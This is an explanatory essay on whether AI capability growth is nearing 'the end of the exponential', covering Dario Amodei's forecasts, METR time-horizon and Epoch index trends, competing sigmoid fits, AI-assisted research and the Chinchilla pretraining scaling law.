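# The end of the exponential in AI progress, and the use of current models to build their successors

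## What does "the end of the exponential" mean?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase "the end of the exponential" in February 2026 to mean the point at which AI models match human experts in most intellectual work. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can then write, reason and operate software. To many people the phrase suggests that progress is about to stop, and some do expect that. A related dispute is about AI's role in its own development. Models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, and this may be bringing their successors closer.

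The remark comes from Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, published on 13 February. Patel, a podcaster, asked what had changed most in three years. Amodei answered that the technology had advanced about as he expected, from the level of a smart high school student to a smart college student and on into doctoral and professional work, with coding further ahead. He was surprised by how little the public had noticed. The end he had in mind was the top of this scale of human ability. He later said that "the exponential will continue" even after models get there, though the practical value of extra intelligence might shrink once they had, for instance, solved human biology.

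Amodei calls the endpoint a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel recited the company's description of it as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and can interact with the physical world. Amodei said that no such systems existed yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if they did.

He has kept to that meaning since. In April he told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a year or two more of the same trend would probably be enough for the country of geniuses. Others have read the phrase differently. In *long live the exponential*, the podcaster Emily Laird used it to discuss how expensive "more data,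 more compute, bigger models" had become, and why the next gains might have to come from research breakthroughs. Anthropic doesn't treat continued growth as certain either. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in January that "the exponential continues until it doesn't", and that the company could be wrong to assume it will continue, according to The Decoder's report on her CNBC interview.

"The end of the exponential" can refer to at least two claims, and the use of AI to build AI adds another. Amodei makes the arrival claim, that the exponential is near its end because models will soon match human experts in most cognitive work. The scaling-limit claim is that it is near its end because adding compute (computation) and data will soon yield much less or cost more than anyone can pay. The feedback claim is that models speed up AI progress, perhaps increasingly, by helping to develop their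 successors.

### Why Amodei expects arrival

Amodei traces his view to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its thesis is that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much. They are the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable. (The objective is whatever training pushes the model to get better at.)

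Modern training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns reward. Researchers have long had scaling laws for pretraining, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to the compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used. Patel objected that nobody had published an equivalent for RL. Amodei replied that other companies had reported scores on mathematics contests rising log-linearly with training, meaning that multiplying training time by a given factor added a similar number of points each time. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, but gave no figures for this wider set.

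He also expects RL to generalise as its training tasks become more varied, just as pretraining did when its data broadened. OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web text, began to generalise and could even continue numerical patterns it had never seen. He says RL is broadening in the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

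Patel countered that a system with a human's ability to learn would master a spreadsheet or a web browser on the job, without purpose-built training environments. Amodei granted that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of words and people do not, but he guessed that the puzzle doesn't matter. He placed training somewhere between human evolution and individual learning, and argued that a trained model already learns well from material it is given. The comparison with evolution might explain why models need so much data, but it is not evidence that the gap between models and people will close.

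Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and about half to technical uncertainty. Later in the interview he said "99%, 95%" for the same period, so the figures are best read as strong confidence rather than calculated probabilities. He called his shorter forecast of one to three years a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing".

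He was more confident about coding, and predicted that within one or two years models would do software engineering from end to end, including setting technical direction. He distinguished this from weaker milestones, such as models writing 90% of the lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion" and said had already happened at Anthropic. The next milestones are writing 100% of the lines, then doing 90% of an engineer's whole job (including testing features, setting up computing clusters and writing memos), then doing all of it. Even then, he said, engineers might move on to managing the models.

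The technical doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check. A program either passes its tests or fails, and RL can use that result as a reward. Planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR provides no such signal. Amodei said that skills were already spreading from checkable tasks to the others, and that if they spread only partly, models would do every checkable task but only some of the others. Patel thought the emphasis on verification showed a lack of belief that the models generalise at all.

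That doubt deserves more weight than 5% suggests, because most measurements of progress also use checkable tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's own capability index in late 2026 and warned that the index covers work that is easy to verify and might overstate real improvement. Fast gains on such tasks are weak evidence of progress on tasks that are hard to check, where Amodei is least sure.

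### Exponential growth of what?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Amodei illustrated this to CBS in September 2026 by counting one, two, four, eight, sixteen, thirty-two, according to The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026). Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications.

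S-shaped growth starts out almost like exponential growth and then flattens towards a ceiling. A standard S-curve that begins at 1 and has a ceiling of 100 runs roughly 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4 over the same five steps. For the first three steps the two series differ by less than 7%, which noisy data could easily hide, so a good exponential fit to past data does not rule out flattening later. Scores on any test marked out of 100% also have to flatten eventually, whether or not the models taking it keep improving.

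Log-linear growth describes how an output responds to an input: the output rises by a fixed amount each time the input multiplies by a fixed factor. Suppose a model's score on some test follows

score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(training compute),

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Suppose also that compute triples every year, which is about the rate Amodei gave for the whole industry.

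| Year | Training compute | Compute added that year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 40.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 44.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 54 | 59.1 |

The score rises by a steady 4.8 points a year, but each year's rise takes three times as much additional compute as the last. A developer who added only 2 units every year would have 9 units and a score of 49.5 in year 4, which is half the gain from tripling compute each year. In this example, "AI is growing exponentially" is true only of compute, because the score grows linearly. The same arithmetic explains a business decision that Amodei described. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute multiplies research compute by only 1.4, which in this example adds about 1.5 points.

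Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If better methods double efficiency every year while training compute triples, effective compute grows sixfold and the score gains 7.8 points a year. If training compute then stopped growing, better methods would still add 3 points a year. Inference compute is the computation spent running a trained model, including on long reasoning before it answers. Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its score, with no change in its training.

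The choice of measure matters as much. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A "five-hour" model therefore fails about half of five-hour tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its zero point is arbitrary, so scores can be compared by difference but not by ratio. Steady progress therefore looks like a straight line on the ECI and like repeated doubling on the time horizon, which is roughly what METR has recorded so far.

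Both can describe the same advance. Suppose that in the example every 5 points of score doubled a model's time horizon. At 7.8 points a year, the horizon would nearly triple annually while the score rose linearly. This helps explain an apparent contradiction between two of Amodei's statements. In the interview he spoke of "log returns to scale"; in June he wrote that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". In the example, ten times the compute gives four times the horizon, which is less than proportional. The horizon grows exponentially over time only because effective compute does. The two statements agree if the June one refers to this growth over time. Taken literally, it describes capabilities growing exponentially with compute, which is much faster than log-linear returns would allow.

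Revenue is another exponential. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd put the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026 up to the time he wrote. Combined growth can accelerate even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's does, because OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep its pace once it made up most of the market.

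### Assistance and recursive self-improvement

The idea behind the feedback claim predates language models. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eryk Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the later term, recursive self-improvement. In its strict sense, the term means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention, as The Indian Express defines it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

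People often use the term for much less. In October 2026, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models, as quoted in a personal newsletter, The Random Archivist's *2027*. Brin was describing models that assist researchers, which is also mostly what METR found at Anthropic that autumn. According to The Indian Express, humans there remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

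In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean W. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, clearly distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for more railway. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball saw ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. His employer has an interest in that conclusion, but his test, which is to ask who specifies the tasks, is useful. If people choose the goals and models execute them, people are still part of the loop.

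A September 2026 preprint by researchers in China, which had not been peer reviewed, sorts systems into five levels, from largely human-led development to systems that improve how they improve themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covers the preprint and an experiment from earlier that year, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds testing training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model, adjusting its approach after each round. The model's benchmark results improved modestly. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AIs generating better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He pointed out that computer systems have refined their own performance for decades, and argued that real self-improvement would also need better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing.

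Bentley's objection applies to the strict sense but not to the feedback claim, which requires only that models help build their successors. In February Amodei guessed that coding models were making Anthropic 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months before. Such a gain can be real and valuable without leading to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

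### Which claims can be true together

Arrival and a scaling limit are compatible if models reach expert level before scaling reaches its limit. Amodei believes something close to this. He told Patel that compute was tripling each year, that the economy might one day grow 10 to 20% a year with AI's help, and that "at some point you run out of money". The two claims conflict only if scaling reaches its limit while models are still well short of human experts and better methods can't make up the difference.

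Feedback is compatible with either of the other two claims, and all three could turn out true, or none of them. If scaling stalls, faster research can partly replace it. In the numerical example, flat compute leaves a gain of 3 points a year, but if AI assistance raised the yearly improvement in methods from twofold to fourfold, the gain would be 6 points, more than the gain from tripling compute alone. Flat compute could limit this effect, though, because research on new methods uses compute for experiments. Feedback would also bring arrival forward, but plain scaling might be enough to reach it without feedback. Models could also make their developers much faster at improving checkable skills without ever matching experts at the rest.

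Amodei's coding forecast will have missed if engineers still have to set the technical direction of software projects in early 2028. The deadline for his hunch about the country of geniuses is a year later. Missing both would not disprove his ten-year figure. A widening gap between AI's performance on work that a machine can check and on work that a machine can't would be earlier and more informative evidence against his forecasts.

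Under log-linear returns, each extra unit of compute already adds less than the one before, so that decline alone doesn't show that scaling has reached a limit. Defenders of the scaling-limit claim have to show that the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute is shrinking, or that nobody can pay for the next one. Several more tenfold increases at the usual pace, each with the usual gain, would be strong evidence against the claim.

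Faster progress alone would not establish the feedback claim, since faster growth in compute could produce the same curve. Evidence against the claim would be models getting much better at coding and research while progress, for a given amount of compute and human effort, stayed flat. Patel raised a similar objection, asking why, if coding models help so much, the company with the best one does not pull away, and the leaders instead keep "shifting around the podium every few months". Amodei answered that a 5% speed-up had been too small to notice, and that the advantage was now growing gradually. He added that Anthropic could not fully stop rival developers from using its models internally. If rivals also benefit from those models, a comparison between companies could miss the speed-up even where it is large.

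## Has AI capability grown exponentially, and is the curve bending?

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that AI capability has grown exponentially. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. Epoch AI's index has also climbed faster since 2024. Neither record showed a slowdown by November 2026, but an approaching slowdown would barely show in either until it was close. Records of real work at OpenAI and Google give much shorter horizons, and at high reliability those horizons seem to be growing slowly.

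### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models. An AI agent, a model connected to tools and run in a loop, attempts each task six times.

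METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the curve gives the values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β).

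Claude Opus 4.5's first measured horizons, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a gentle slope, with a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 28% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours, five times its 50% horizon. A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

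METR plots the natural logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that led the field, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by b a year, the horizon doubles every (ln 2)/b years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, which is the main reason for using human time as the scale. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the horizons from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than either.

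### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and retested 14 models on it. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for some of those models, plus one that METR tested only on the old suite and one later model.

| Model | Release | First suite | Suite 1.1 | Confidence interval, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
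| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 | 300–3,960 |

The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, suite 1.1 | Growth per year, suite 1.1 |
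|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns.)

A single exponential would give roughly the same doubling time from any starting date. These doubling times get shorter as the start date moves later, so any bend in the curve is upwards. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The first suite also shows acceleration, but less of it.

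In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, so the January figures in the table are somewhat high. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress.

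A shortage of hard tasks is a bigger problem. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails often enough, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. For 26 of those 31, METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. He quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

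In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, according to "AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it", a post in the newsletter *Faster, Please!* METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gave results from a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. The best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, reported by The Information and taken here from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer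 than the 89 days METR gave in January, but the difference is poor evidence of a slowdown because the tasks had changed and METR had made its correction in between.

### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on METR's supply of long tasks. In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The top score rose by about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 14 a year from o1 to Astra. Epoch's analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the speedup to April 2024 and puts the later rate about 90% above the earlier one.

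OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the comparison in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points gained on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months. At the rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, it should double every seven or eight months. Both are close to what METR found. The match shows that the two measures sped up at about the same time and by about the same amount, but it doesn't independently confirm the length of any model's horizon, because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

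Anthropic's internal version of the index has bent upwards more sharply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi, quotes METR's estimate that this version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone would fit steady growth with one jump at Mythos. The sustained acceleration appears when the unreleased models are included. METR warned that the index also favours work that is easy to verify.

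Whether AI progress counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Neither the straight line on Epoch's index nor the repeated doubling on METR's is therefore the true shape of progress. The useful test of the scaling-limit claim is whether a measure departs from its own earlier trend, and in which direction. Up to November 2026, the departures on both measures were upwards.

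### A sigmoid through the same data

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania drew a different curve through METR's points. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the original horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. A sigmoid gains more minutes each month until its inflection point, and fewer each month afterwards. METR had tried such a curve and reported an inflection far in the future. Ge and his co-authors found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

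They also proposed a model with two parts, because they think two separate technologies drove the growth. The first is the base model, which improved as developers scaled up its data and size. The second is reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, which began with o1. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models without this training. If both parts follow sigmoids, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's horizons are about the same as those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and then they level off. The researchers also tried exponentials for the two parts, and splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials.

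They compared the fits by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted and actual values. The last column gives its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
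| Two parts, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The sigmoid's lead is less impressive than it looks. The researchers scored each curve on the same 15 points they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable numbers. They also measured errors in raw minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons decide the result almost alone. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10.8 minutes, twice the 5.4 that METR measured, that adds 29 to the sum of squared errors, while a miss of only 20% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 1,200. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where a miss by a given factor counts the same for every model. The single sigmoid was the only one of the five curves that the researchers chose specifically to minimise errors in minutes.

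They acknowledge these weaknesses, call the comparison unfair, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Still, the single sigmoid implies a specific ceiling, because a sigmoid's ceiling is exactly twice its height at the inflection. On METR's first suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, so the ceiling should be close to 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

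Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored 289 minutes on the same suite, 40% above that ceiling, and METR had published the score in December 2025, before the paper appeared. That result is weak evidence on its own, because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Later results show that progress did not plateau at three and a half hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, three and a half times the ceiling, and Mythos Preview reached about 16. Those two scores come from suite 1.1, but the change of suite raised no retested model's score by more than 55%.

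The two-part model holds up for longer because its second inflection came only in June 2026. Its ceiling can also be estimated, though less exactly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours in June 2026, roughly where both this model and METR's line should be. Reasoning would then be halfway to its ceiling, so it could at most double the total. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the plateau would be no higher than about 12 hours. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is more than three times that. This suggests that the two-part model fails too, but the evidence is weaker than it is against the single sigmoid, because the tasks are new and the figure is second-hand.

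### Why a bend is hard to see in advance

Two failed curves don't rule out a plateau further ahead. Before its inflection at time t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L,

L / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)),

closely follows the exponential L × e^((t − t₀)/τ). The time constant τ is how long the exponential takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, which is 1.44 doubling times. Dividing the first expression by the second gives 1 / (1 + e^((t − t₀)/τ)). Three time constants before the inflection this is 0.953, so the logistic curve lies only 5% below the exponential. The gap is 12% at two time constants, 27% at one and 50% at the inflection itself.

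With a four-month doubling time, three time constants are about 17 months. If the curve's inflection were 17 months away, today's horizon would be 5% below the exponential trend. That gap would be hard to detect, because the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end. Even if the inflection were six months away, the shortfall would be 27%, half the change in GPT-5's score when METR replaced some of its tasks. Three time constants before its inflection, the curve is at 1/21 of its ceiling. A 16-hour horizon could therefore still grow to about 340 hours, or about eight working weeks, before levelling off, which could matter a great deal in practice.

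METR rejects logistic fits for a related reason. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in them lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and his co-authors agree that the data alone can't exclude either shape, so they rely on an argument about technology.

The paper argues that several S-curves in succession can look like one exponential. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The paper's proof covers the product of k identical sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. Before the first inflection, all k factors are growing, and the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Each factor soon stops contributing to growth after it passes its inflection. With three factors, the growth rate steps down from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to roughly zero.

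Progress from a fixed set of technologies therefore slows well before the last one is exhausted, and growth at a steady rate needs new ones. Suppose that a new technique begins every year, and that each multiplies the time horizon by eight over that year, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. After three years the horizon is 512 times longer, having doubled every four months on average, and its growth looks like a straight line with ripples on a logarithmic chart. If no fourth technique arrives, growth stops, and nobody could have predicted this from the line alone.

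On this account, scaling up base models produced the first wave of growth, and reasoning produced the second. Extending METR's line then means betting that more breakthroughs will arrive on time. The researchers grant that the bet is reasonable, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade. They leave open whether another one as large as reasoning is coming, and a curve fitted to past time horizons can't settle that question. Their account also assumes that gains from larger base models had run out, which is a separate dispute.

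### Horizons on real work

Benchmark results can also rise exponentially while AI improves more slowly at the work people care about. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result, not just whether it passes an automatic test. Nathan Witkin stresses this difference in *Against the METR graph*, pointing out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR's sample of human testers was very small and biased.

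METR accepts that its measurements of how long tasks take people are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. It compares the people it hires to new employees or freelancers. If every time were too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. That is possible, because METR has done the least timing on the longest tasks.

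Naam, writing in November 2026, makes the stronger claim that time horizons are much shorter on real work and that the gap is widening. He relies on internal data that two companies have published. OpenAI reported in September, and again with a revised method in November, how often its coding agents completed research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Naam estimates from these data that the 80% time horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The usual conversion from Epoch's index to METR's scale gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast published in 2025, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

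Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Some of the remaining gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' times, which Naam says could account for a factor of up to 10. If the full factor of 10 applied, the gaps would shrink to factors of about 3 and 4. A gap that stays the same size would also only delay the forecast progress. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace, and Naam notes that even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore rests on his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply.

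OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates that allow a rough check over a longer period. They cover two groups of tasks, which OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. If every task is assigned the geometric midpoint of its group (2.8 or 5.7 hours), METR's formula can be solved for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
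| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks, so the curve of success against task length became flatter, and its 80% point moved little. Each curve is based on only two figures, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used to calculate them, so the exact horizon lengths are not very reliable. But the calculation suggests that the slow growth Naam found is more in reliability than in what agents can sometimes do. On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together.

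One explanation is that many failures at work have little to do with the length of the task. An agent may lack background that everyone in the office has, or may receive a request that nobody could carry out. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says his conclusions hold after he adjusts for such cases. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. According to iXBT, OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers assigned harder work over time, but overstate it if they learned to pick work that suits the agents.

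METR's November suite partly measures this kind of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and found the results unsurprising, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

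These failures show that models are behind on judgement, but they don't show how fast models are catching up. GPT-4 was also far behind on hour-long programming tasks in 2023, and METR could see the trend only because it kept testing later models.

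## Is pretraining reaching its limit?

The University of Pennsylvania researchers who forecast a plateau in time horizons assumed that base models had almost stopped improving. This was nearly true of OpenAI's models from early 2023 to late 2025, when the models' error in predicting text barely changed. The error began to fall again in 2026, so pretraining has not reached a permanent limit. But each further gain needs far more compute and text than the last, and developers could run out of publicly available human writing within a few years.

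### What the scaling law predicts

The standard scaling law for pretraining comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at the AI company DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model in the paper. The team trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

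L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error that comes from the model's limited size, where N is its number of parameters. B/D^β is the error that comes from limited training text, where D is the number of tokens. Only the last two terms can shrink, and their sum is the reducible loss.

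The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The last two terms are its reducible loss, which is about 0.25.

Halving the reducible loss means halving both terms. Halving the first takes 7.7 times as many parameters (N), since 2^(1/0.34) is 7.7. Halving the second takes 11.9 times as much text (D), since 2^(1/0.28) is 11.9. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so it would need 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute. Chinchilla's total loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.81.

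Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) checked the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*. They reconstructed the original data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gives a higher floor and implies that progress requires a less extreme increase in resources.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
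|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 49 times |

The corrected constants also agree better with DeepMind's practice. They imply that the best ratio for a model with Chinchilla's compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what DeepMind used.

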